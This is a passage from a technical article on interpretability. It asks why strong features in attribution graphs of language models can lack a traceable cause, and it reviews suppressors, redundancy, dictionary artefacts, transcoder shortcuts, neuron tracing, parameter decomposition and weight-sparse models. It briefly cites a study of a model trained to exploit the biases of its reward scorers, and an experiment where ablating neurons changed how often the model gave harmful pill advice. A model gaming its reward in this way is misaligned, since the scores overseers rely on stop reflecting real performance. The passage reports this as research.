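where the subscripts refer to the two prompts and s runs over every source active on either of them. In the invented example, the chat features contribute 6 − 6 = 0 to the difference, and the features for known people contribute 0 − (−5) = 5. The missing suppressor therefore accounts for all of it. The target's encoder bias cancels exactly, although other constants may change slightly because attention and normalisation differ between the prompts.

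Those differences also complicate the other terms. An edge can change because the source fired more strongly or because attention carried its signal differently, and tracing the change in attention requires QK attribution. The comparison is cleanest when the prompts differ by one word and have the same number of tokens.

The cause one finds also depends on which prompts one compares. The companion study examined a model trained to exploit known biases in the systems that scored its answers. A feature for these biases fired on all 100 short chat prompts, but on only one of the same texts without chat formatting. Comparing two chat prompts would not have revealed the formatting as the cause, because both contain it.

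A researcher also needs some idea of what to change. Ameisen and colleagues suggest reducing the guesswork by switching off each active feature in turn and watching for silent features that become active. This could reveal which active features suppress a silent one. To find a suppressor that was itself silent, a researcher could instead switch on silent features and see which of them turn off the target, but a large dictionary contains far too many to try them all.

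Suppressors are hard to find from the dictionary's weights alone, even though these weights do not depend on the prompt. If one feature's decoder vectors have a negative inner product with another's encoder vector, the first can suppress the second. But in a dictionary with millions of features, many large weights connect features that never fire together and may have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by favouring pairs that are often active together. This also discards good suppressors, because they are rarely active at the same time as their targets.

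### Causes that can replace each other

Researchers often test a suspected cause by switching it off. If nothing changes, another cause may have been enough by itself. Gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change, can miss causes for the same reason.

Suppose an attention head chooses between two positions. Two features each add 5 to the first position's score, for a total of 10, and the second position's score is 0. The softmax function gives the first position 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹⁰), or 99.995%, of the attention. Removing either feature lowers this only to 99.3%. Estimating the effect of this removal from the gradient at the original scores gives an even smaller drop, of about 0.02 percentage points. But removing both features lowers the attention to 50%.

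The head's response is saturated, meaning its attention weight is so close to the maximum that small changes in the score hardly matter. One remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over many points between a baseline without the two features and the actual input. This credits each feature with half of the rise from 50% to nearly 100%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which reviews earlier methods, also mentions AtP*, a 2024 method that corrects gradient-based estimates of which components matter.

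The edges of an attribution graph do not saturate, because they are terms in an exact sum. If two parents each contribute 5 units to a feature, the graph lists both. But researchers can miss a cause when they test the parents one at a time. If the feature's threshold is 4, either parent can keep it on, so the two form an OR gate, and removing only one doesn't turn the feature off. If the threshold is 8, the feature needs both parents, so they form an AND gate, although the edges are the same.

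*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that the usual test, which disrupts one component of a normal run, cannot recover complete OR gates. The reverse test, which restores one component of a disrupted run, recovers OR gates but misses parts of AND gates, so a researcher needs both tests. The paper also shows that the smallest circuit that best reproduces a model's behaviour contains only one branch of each OR gate. A circuit can therefore reproduce the behaviour and still omit a cause that would have been sufficient.

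Removing a component to test its importance can also change how the rest of the model behaves. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described the Hydra effect, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises as backup heads increasing their contribution when researchers remove important attention heads. Wang and colleagues found similar backups the same year in a circuit for identifying indirect objects. If a backup does little on a normal run, the original trace correctly gives it a small weight. But when researchers remove the true cause, the backup can still make that cause look unnecessary.

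CLT features may have the same problem. When Chen and colleagues changed one feature at a time, an average of only about 185 features on Gemma and 255 on Llama had any measurable effect. They attribute this to redundancy and compensation. For example, the J feature had a negative synergy of about −0.38 with a feature for "Jacob", which suggests the two supply overlapping evidence. But redundancy explains small effects better than effects of exactly zero, so limited numerical precision may also contribute.

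Ameisen and colleagues found a more reassuring result for effects between features. On the prompts they plotted, few pairs of features had a large calculated influence but no ablation effect. But they held attention patterns and the MLP outputs of a few layers fixed while removing each feature, so less of the model could change to compensate.

Joint ablations can reveal redundancy, but the results are easy to misread. If either of two features could replace the other, removing each alone would do little, and removing both would do much more than the sum of the separate effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found combined effects smaller than the sum in a model of gene activity. Removing two features together had 74% of the effect expected from adding their separate effects, and removing three had 59%. The paper interprets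 this as redundancy, but it fits features that depend on each other at least as well.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* looks for backup components by removing a known component and then measuring whether removing each other component has a larger effect than it did before. For an orphan activation, one could remove a suspected parent and then look for features whose removal now weakens the activation.

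Another approach is to remove a whole circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models. The second search found almost nothing that could reproduce the behaviour, which is good evidence against a compact backup circuit. But according to the paper, the search could have missed a backup spread over many more edges.

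## Could the feature be an artefact of the dictionary?

Looking for a feature's cause makes sense only if the model computes that feature. A dictionary may reproduce the model's activations with features that the model does not use as units in its computation. The trace of such a feature can stop because no step in the model produces it. The trace can also reach the prompt but describe a step that the model never performs, so an artefact can appear to have an upstream cause.

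### Features that appear in only one training run

If a feature is a real variable of the model, one might expect a second dictionary trained on the same model to contain it too. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed.

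Two dictionaries don't list their features in the same order, so the features first have to be paired. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each feature exactly one partner and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They did this once for encoder vectors and once for decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The similarities formed one high cluster and one low one, so a slightly different cut-off would probably not change the result much.

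The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. Two larger dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

The unshared features may still be real. One of them fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it fired better than average (0.865 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect). Yet its assigned partner had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of words. A model probably contains more describable patterns than one dictionary can hold, and the random start affects which of them the dictionary learns. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it.

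Recurrence across dictionaries doesn't prove that a feature is real, either, because two dictionaries trained with the same objective on the same data can contain the same artefact.

### What counts as the same feature?

Comparing weight vectors is only one way to decide whether two features match. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) also compares the inputs on which features fire and how the model's output changes when each is removed. It proves that decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even if both dictionaries reconstruct everything perfectly. For example, two features might write the same "negative opinion" direction, one on film reviews and the other on restaurant reviews. Their decoder similarity would be 1 and their activation similarity 0.

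For an orphan activation, whether two features fire on the same texts matters more than whether they write the same vector. A trace explains why a feature fired, which depends on its encoder, so features that fire on different texts have different causes even if they write the same vector.

Splitting complicates the comparison further. Suppose one dictionary has a feature for French text, and another divides the same texts among four features with the same decoder vector. If each of the four has a quarter of the original's average squared activation, its activation similarity to the original is √(1/4) = 0.5. A one-to-one matching pairs the French feature with one of the four and leaves the other three without a counterpart, although nothing is missing from either dictionary. Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this by dividing each feature's weight among several partners, so each of the four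 would get a quarter here.

Some of the differences between training runs may therefore come from how each run divides concepts, rather than from which concepts the model has. But near-copies can't explain most of the differences, because the fraction of shared features hardly changed when Paulo and Belrose let several features share the same nearest neighbour.

### Random models and random dictionaries

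A clear description is also weaker evidence than it seems that a feature is not an artefact. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then used a language model to predict where each feature would fire, based on its description. In many settings, especially with larger models, these predictions were about as good for the random models as for the trained ones. The predictions were near chance in a control where every occurrence of a token received a fresh random vector. Text contains many sparse patterns, and a random network seems to preserve enough of them for an SAE to find features that people can describe.

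In trained models, though, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, while those in random models stayed tied to one token or a few. A feature tied to one token has an obvious upstream cause, the token itself. So the result gives little reason to dismiss an orphan that responds to something abstract in a late layer, such as a harmful request.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with partly random dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They either froze the encoder or decoder vectors at their random starting values or let the decoder vectors move only a limited distance from those values. These SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for precise edits to the model's behaviour.

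The limited-movement baseline still leaves room for learning. Each vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting vector, so a component of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 is free to learn. This may also affect measurements of seed dependence, because Korznikov and colleagues noticed that the decoder vectors of ordinary SAEs tend to stay near their random starts. Suppose two such vectors start perpendicular to each other, and the free component of each learns the same new direction, perpendicular to both starts. Although they have learned the same thing, their similarity is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the 0.7 cut-off.

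Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare. Four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were the most frequent ones. The test is harsh, since 20 active features in 100 dimensions are more crowded than the 80 to 320 in 2,304 dimensions that the researchers allowed for Gemma. Still, the results suggest more caution about orphans that fire rarely than about those that fire often.

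### Features for computations the model does not perform

Transcoders add a risk that SAEs don't have. A transcoder is meant to represent how the MLP computes its output from its input, and it can misrepresent that computation even when every output is right. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note whose results are presented as preliminary, gives a small example.

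The model in the example replaces each number in its input with its absolute value:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each output depends only on its own input, and a transcoder trained on varied data learns this. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now also learned a feature for that point, which adds

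p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are constants. On p, this one feature does the work of three, so a penalty on activity favours it. The model has no such feature and treats p like any other input.

With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 on p and gives the right output. If the first input drops from 1 to 0.9, the activation falls to 0.9 and the feature lowers all three outputs, whereas the model lowers only the first. Tracing the feature on p would still show three clear parents. Real training data contain many repeated passages, such as software licences, which could produce similar features. But models also memorise passages, and a feature for a memorised passage is faithful to the model.

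Olah removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match the model's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input. This slightly distorted some of the other features. It is also unclear how closely a transcoder should match a real model's Jacobian, because superposition probably adds small effects to it that a good transcoder should ignore.

### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

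Olah notes that a transcoder can differ only so much from the model's own computation, because it has to predict the model's true state after a single step. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) loosen this constraint, because a feature in the first layer can write directly to the output of the tenth MLP and so replace a computation that the model does in several steps.

Researchers demonstrated this with a circuit they built by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c from d. The first MLP computes

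e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

so that e or f is 1 if a and b differ, and g or h is 1 if c and d differ. The second MLP combines these results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The output i is 1 only if the two values in each pair differ. Per-layer transcoders trained on all 16 possible inputs learned both steps, comparing the values in each pair and then combining the results. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also reconstructed every output perfectly, but with no active features in the second layer. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one input for which i is 1 and wrote that answer directly to the second MLP's output. The feature that should combine the two comparisons was missing, and no error node indicated this.

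The sparsity penalty encourages this. In the loss that Ameisen and colleagues use, an active feature costs

λ tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

where a is its activation, W joins its decoder vectors for all layers into one long vector, and λ and c are constants. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, ‖W‖ is √N. Writing to two layers therefore costs about 1.41 times as much as writing to one while the penalty is small, and almost nothing extra once tanh has levelled off. A second active feature would double the cost.

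Critics pointed out that a single MLP could compute the same function, and asked whether the missing step matters if the outputs are right. One reply is that the circuit does use two steps, because cutting the connection between them breaks it. Another critic argued that unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing values other than +1 and −1. For example, with a = 0.5, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the circuit returns 0.5, but training on the original 16 inputs doesn't require the lookup table to do the same.

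The evidence from language models is weaker. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers studied how the model continues a standard software licence with "sell". Per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Reversing these features changed "sell" to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart in a CLT, whose graph suggested pure memorisation.

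One commenter thought this showed only that the CLT had missed a particular feature. The researchers answered that the penalty makes such misses likely. However, different teams trained the two dictionaries, and nobody knows which account of the licence is right. The per-layer transcoders could be adding steps that the model doesn't take. An obvious remedy for the CLT is to penalise a feature separately for each layer it writes to, but when someone tried this on Qwen 3, the distribution of active features across layers changed little.

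Like the lookup features for addition, such a shortcut leads back to the input and creates no orphan on its own, but it could create one on an unusual prompt. The CLT has no feature for the general computation, so if no entry in the lookup table fits, the MLP's output ends up in an error node and any feature that depends on it has no traceable parent. The refusal of the scrambled request might be an example, though there is no direct evidence for this.

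### What a large activation means

Orphan activations are strong by definition, but a strong activation doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared three predictors of how much the output changed. A feature's influence over all paths was the best predictor, followed by the weight of its direct edge to the output, and then the size of its activation.

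One reason is that the scale of an activation is partly arbitrary. If you double a feature's encoder vector and threshold and halve its decoder vectors, its activation doubles but its output stays the same. SAEs usually avoid this by fixing the length of each decoder vector at 1. The CLT penalty above depends on activation times decoder length, and this product is a better measure for comparing features. Rescaling leaves the error share unchanged, since it multiplies all of a feature's inputs by the same factor.

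A large activation can also come mostly from input that is the same on every prompt. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 9.5 and always receives 9 units of input. A particular word adds 1 unit, so the feature fires with an activation of 10. The word supplies only a tenth of the activation, but it is the reason the feature fired on this prompt. A researcher looking for an upstream cause about as large as the activation would find only the constant input.

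### Features that are almost always on

SAEs typically contain some "dense" features, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, so often that asking why they fired on one prompt makes little sense. These features reflect something in the model, at least as a group, although researchers long suspected that they were by-products of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost no dense features appeared in a new SAE when the directions they represent were removed from the activations of Gemma 2 2B before training. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features had no such effect.

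Most of the very frequent features come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors. Activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to describe a quantity that varies in both directions. One feature is on when the quantity is clearly above its middle value and the other when it is clearly below, so it is normal for one of the two to be on. The useful question about these features is what changed the quantity.

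Sun and colleagues identified the functions of several kinds of dense feature, some of which would be hard to trace for reasons already discussed. One kind tracks how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. In models with rotary embeddings, token embeddings contain no positions, so this information has to come from attention, whose patterns the graph treats as fixed. Another kind affects how confident the model is in its prediction. Removing a pair of these features lowered the output's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, but the effect shrank considerably when the researchers froze the model's normalisation. Attribution graphs also freeze normalisation, so they would give these features too little influence.

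A third kind of feature seems to stand for different things in different texts. One pair of opposite features distinguished facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues strengthened one member of such a pair, a language model could usually tell which side the continuation favoured if it was given examples from the same text. Given examples from other texts, it judged 53% to 80% of cases unclear. A label based on other texts would be wrong for such a feature and might make its true parents look irrelevant.

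Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they found. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of several sparse features, in which case looking for a single cause would be a mistake.

The first token of a text is a more extreme case of the same problem. It can attend only to itself, so if every text begins with the same marker, all activations at that position are identical on every prompt. Any feature active there is active on every prompt, and its trace can end only at the marker, at biases or at errors. Many transformers also have "massive activations", mostly at this position, in which a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values far above the rest and barely change with the text.

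Activations at the opening marker can affect features elsewhere because many attention heads put much of their weight on this first token when no other position is relevant. A feature elsewhere may then receive a large, nearly constant input through attention. In the graph, this input could appear as an edge from the marker, which contains no information about the rest of the prompt. If the dictionary reconstructs the first position badly, the input could instead appear as a large contribution from an error node. The feature would then have a high error share, but the error would contain no information about the prompt and would largely cancel in a comparison with another prompt.

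## Do other ways of dividing the network leave fewer activations unexplained?

Error nodes exist because a dictionary only approximates the model. Other methods trace through the model's own neurons or weights, or through models trained to have few connections. Their graphs contain no error nodes, but these methods still leave things unexplained elsewhere.

| Method | Units of the trace | Where the unexplained part goes |
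|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries | Learned features | Error nodes |
| Neuron tracing | The MLPs' own neurons | Neurons with mixed meanings and many small edges |
| Parameter decomposition | Simple pieces of the weight matrices | Pieces that the method treats as unimportant |
| Weight-sparse training | Neurons and weights of a specially trained model | Differences between that model and ordinary ones |

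### Tracing through neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries partly because circuits made of neurons seemed far too large to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons measured neurons at the wrong place. An MLP in Llama 3.1 8B, the model they mainly studied, computes

h = SiLU(Gx) × (Ux), y = Dh

where G, U and D are weight matrices, × multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), with σ an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Earlier work had used the entries of the output y. Arora and colleagues used the entries of h, each of which is the activation of one neuron. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives the model a reason to line up meaningful quantities with single neurons. D then mixes the neurons, so single entries of y have no such special status. Using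 h made circuits about 100 times smaller.

They used RelP (relevance patching) to trace a neuron's inputs. RelP freezes attention patterns and normalisation, as circuit tracing does, and also freezes σ. With these frozen, a neuron's activation is a constant times the product of two linear quantities, its entries of Gx and Ux. Suppose these entries are 3 and 2. Since σ(3) is about 0.95, the activation is 0.95 × 3 × 2 = 5.7. Multiplying each input by its gradient would credit 5.7 to the inputs of Gx and another 5.7 to those of Ux, which together is twice the activation. RelP halves both, so the contributions add up to the activation.

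This leaves no reconstruction error, but the equal split is a convention. If Ux were 2 on every prompt and only Gx changed, Gx would be the reason the neuron fired, yet it would still get only half the credit. Freezing σ can also mispredict the effect of changing an input. At z = 3, the frozen slope of SiLU is 0.95 and the true slope is 1.09. At z = −3, the frozen slope is +0.05 and the true slope is −0.09, so the edge has the wrong sign for predicting that effect.

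Arora and colleagues tested their circuits on subject–verb agreement. They set every unit outside a circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form survived:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] ÷ [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

Here m is the size of the preference, such as for "are" over "is" after "The parents". About 200 neurons gave a faithfulness close to 1, and circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE features. This is strong evidence that neuron circuits can be manageable, although the test sentences came from the same four templates as the sentences used to find the circuits.

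The connections were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges, or about 100 per neuron, to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. So even when all of a neuron's causes are known, there may be too many of them to explain why it fired.

They also traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 neurons with high attribution. They picked out 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups in Anthropic's companion study. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Steering a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state for most of a set of 50 such questions.

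Some labels fit less well. The "Dallas" group contains a neuron described as responding mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group contains one for words ending in "un". The researchers also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. Any neuron that depended mainly on those 12 would seem to have no cause.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) and related papers suggest that interest in neurons is growing. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* cites evidence of sparse neuron computation in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

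### What automatic labelling of neurons adds

Reading hundreds of neurons by hand is slow, so the same team automated it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds a circuit with RelP, then computes two profiles for each neuron: how much of its activation traces back to each token of the prompt, and how much it promotes each candidate output. It groups neurons with similar profiles and uses language models to label the groups. On the Dallas question, switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

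A trace can also reach the prompt without explaining anything. In later layers, most of the attribution went to the start-of-text marker, which is the same in every prompt. The researchers suspect this comes from the default attention described earlier, which goes to the marker, and they leave this attribution out of the profiles.

A labelled group of neurons can still be poorly understood. One prompt led Llama to give harmful advice about pills in 28% of its replies. Switching off 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate of harmful replies to 88%, as expected from the label, though it also made more replies incoherent. But switching off 23 neurons labelled "medication safety deflection" lowered the rate to 0%, the opposite of what was expected.

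### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Neurons and features describe what is active on a prompt. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide the weights that produce those activations. They write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term is a subcomponent, a piece of the matrix that outputs u scaled by the input's dot product with v. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out.

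A second network learns to estimate how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1, so a subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 may stay, shrink or disappear. The model's output should hardly change for any combination of these multipliers, including combinations that an optimiser chooses to change it as much as possible.

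This test is stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents together. If two of them contribute +3 and −3 to an output, removing both changes nothing, but removing one shifts the output by 3. The stricter test also rules out a lookup table with a separate subcomponent for every training text, because such a table could reproduce every output when only the right entry was on but would fail when other entries were on too. The test therefore guards against the kind of shortcut that Olah's examples showed in transcoders.

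Some evidence suggests that the guard works. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the decomposition always used about 6,500 to 7,000, whereas transcoders used more features almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

The model in this study is small, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its main decomposition uses 9,972 subcomponents, of which about 205 matter at an average token. With all 9,972 switched on and Δ removed, the model's loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.72. With only those of nonzero importance switched on, the loss rose to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The subcomponents that the method treats as unimportant therefore matter quite a lot together.

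An edge in the resulting graph is the gradient times the source's activation times its importance. A source with an importance of zero gets no edge, so a wrong estimate of importance can hide a cause. Such mistakes seem to occur. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, the model's predictions differed from the original by a KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) of 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40.2. It isn't clear how much robustness to demand, though, because a strong enough search can also exploit random noise in circuits that do almost nothing.

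The method also does not clearly explain more than transcoders do. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs, their subcomponents preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders with the same number of active units. This general advantage disappeared when they compared the methods under a range of matched training objectives, although their method performed better when tested on an objective it was not trained for.

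Ordinary transcoder graphs treat attention as fixed, but dividing the weight matrices into subcomponents lets a trace continue to the weights that determine where the model attends. Most subcomponents of the query and key matrices span several heads. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on nearly every token, appear to direct several heads towards recent tokens.

### Six subcomponents or 150

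The number of causes a trace finds depends on how strictly one tests them. After "The princess lost", the small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest subcomponents that could produce this prediction. Six were enough when they simply removed everything else. Some of these carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and the others respond to the verb and promote a pronoun.

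These six subcomponents gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. But when an optimiser chose which of the other subcomponents to remove, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that required the prediction to withstand such removals kept 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. The six raise the probability of "her" but don't suppress parts of the model that would predict something else.

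The short graph is a useful outline, since its subcomponents closely match the strongest paths in the long one, but it leaves out most of the causes of the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have this problem. The 200-neuron circuits for verb agreement might have it too, because a high faithfulness score shows only that the prediction is preserved when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value at once.

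Subcomponents can also have mixed meanings. One of the six fires on female names and on text about women, but also in scientific passages.

### Why an attribution graph is not a computational graph

Even the graph with 150 subcomponents doesn't fully explain the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish an attribution graph from a computational graph, which would specify how each unit's value depends on its inputs, so one could run it without the original model. An attribution graph has one number per edge, which measures how strongly one unit influenced another on one prompt, but not how that influence would change with the input.

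They give the example of an attention head with a saturated softmax, where a gradient understates the effect of removing a source. In the earlier example of such a head, one position's score led by 10 points. If a single key subcomponent supplied that whole lead, its attribution would be only 0.045 percentage points of attention, although removing it would lower that attention by 50 percentage points.

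A feature that depends on this head could then seem to have no important cause, although the responsible subcomponent is in the graph. The edge from the subcomponent to the feature would be so small that pruning would probably remove it. Neuron and transcoder graphs with frozen attention would have no edge there. A finer division of the weights can't fix this by itself, because the mistake comes from summarising a curve by its slope at one point.

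### Models trained to be traceable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) avoided much of the difficulty by training a different sort of model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

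They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task when everything outside the circuit was set to its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well. Removing the circuits badly damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

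One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP has one neuron that detects either kind of opening mark and another whose sign distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Every input to the decision has an identified source, and the explanation includes attention.

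Gao and colleagues also used a circuit that distinguishes nested lists from flat ones to predict the model's errors. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting the error is better evidence that the circuit is understood than a high score on the original task, and the dense models' errors suggest that they may use a similar method.

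Even after weight-sparse training, circuits for harder tasks still spread concepts over several nodes that also have other functions. The successor study *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time in weight-sparse models, but not in dense models. The interpretability therefore seems to come from the training, and an ordinary model may not have the same structure.

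Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, which rules out using them to replace leading models. To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it, with linear maps called bridges to translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on when to write a colon had a weaker effect. Some signals in the two models therefore correspond, but the models could still compute them differently.

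### When one method finds a cause that another misses

No published study seems to have traced the same orphan activation with all of these methods, so there is no direct evidence of which leaves the fewest activations unexplained. If such a comparison found a cause with one choice of units but not with another, the second choice would probably be the reason the cause was missing.

To draw it, one has to explain the same activation both times. This is possible for a dictionary feature, because its pre-activation is a weighted sum of the residual stream, and neurons contribute to that sum too. At any one layer and position, leaving biases aside,

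contribution of all neurons = contribution of the reconstruction + contribution of the error node

Suppose the reconstruction contributes 2 units to a feature's activation and the error node contributes 7, so the neurons contribute 9 in total. If three neurons that respond to scrambled words supply 8 of the 9, and changing them changes the feature's activation, the activation had a fairly simple cause that the dictionary failed to represent.

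The conclusion is weaker if a graph is the only evidence for the new cause, as the six-subcomponent example shows. It also doesn't follow from a cause found in a weight-sparse model, which is a different network, unless a bridge or an intervention connects that cause to the original. And when two methods both fail to find a cause, they may be missing it for the same reason. Transcoder and neuron tracing both freeze attention, so their agreement is little evidence about whether the cause is in attention.

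If every method instead finds only thousands of small contributions, the computation might have no short description. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". But a long list doesn't prove this, because the contributions may belong together, like the 900 small inputs in the earlier example. If they always rise and fall together, a different choice of units would show a single cause.

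A short list doesn't prove the opposite, either. One can always define a unit as the exact vector an MLP wrote on a particular prompt, which would make that unit the only cause. Such a unit explains nothing unless it helps account for other prompts. A fair comparison therefore has to consider how long a description the units need, as well as how many are active. Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a general measure of how simple a subcomponent is, and that a short description of the weights in use is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation.

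Their own graphs show why the number of units is hard to interpret. In the small model, predicting a closing angle bracket involved 158 subcomponents. That is a lot for one character, but most of them seemed to specialise in closing brackets or similar marks, so a reader might be able to describe many of them together.

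## How can one test which explanation holds?

When a strong feature has no visible cause, the tracing may have missed the cause, the dictionary may be unable to represent it, or the feature may be an artefact. No single test separates these explanations, but several together can narrow them down. The table lists six tests, roughly in order of the effort they take for a researcher who already has the necessary dictionaries.

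| Test | Main cost | Established? |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the pruned inputs and add them up | One backward pass | Yes |
| Trace the attention patterns | QK attributions for a few heads | Yes, in a small number of studies |
| Change the words of the prompt | A few runs of the model | Yes |
| Swap in the errors from a matched prompt | Two runs and one backward pass | Proposal, adapted from a common technique |
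| Retrace the feature with other units | Another dictionary, or neuron tracing | Partly; holding the feature fixed across dictionaries is a proposal |
| Train a probe or small dictionary on the error | Errors from thousands of prompts | Established for SAEs; a proposal for error nodes |

### Adding up the inputs

In the earlier example, a feature has a threshold of 4 and a pre-activation of 10. Error nodes contribute 7, and the other inputs, including 200 small ones, contribute a total of 3. The first test is to compute every edge into the feature from the unpruned model, add the constant c(t), and check that the total is 10.

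Any shortfall is input that the graph has left out. If there is no shortfall, the researcher can see which inputs supply the 10 units. If known features had supplied 9 of them, the tracing would have been incomplete and the cause would be in the restored inputs. Here the errors supply 7, so the researcher has to keep looking for the cause.

Researchers can easily read too much into a large group of small inputs. Given 200 features, a researcher can probably find a label loose enough to cover most of them. It is safer to choose the label first, then check on new prompts whether the same kind of input activates the feature.

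### Checking attention

A researcher can quickly check whether an attention pattern matters before tracing it. They find a similar prompt on which the feature is inactive, then recompute the edges with that prompt's attention patterns.

Suppose the 7 units of error reach the feature through one head with an attention weight of 0.7. If the same head has a weight of only 0.05 on the similar prompt, the contribution drops to 0.5 and the pre-activation to 3.5. The feature no longer activates, although the error vector hasn't changed. The QK attributions of Kamath and colleagues can help explain why the head attended so strongly on the original prompt.

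If the borrowed patterns make little difference, attention isn't the missing cause at this step. The calculation holds the earlier features' activations fixed, so attention could still explain why one of them fired.

### Changing the words

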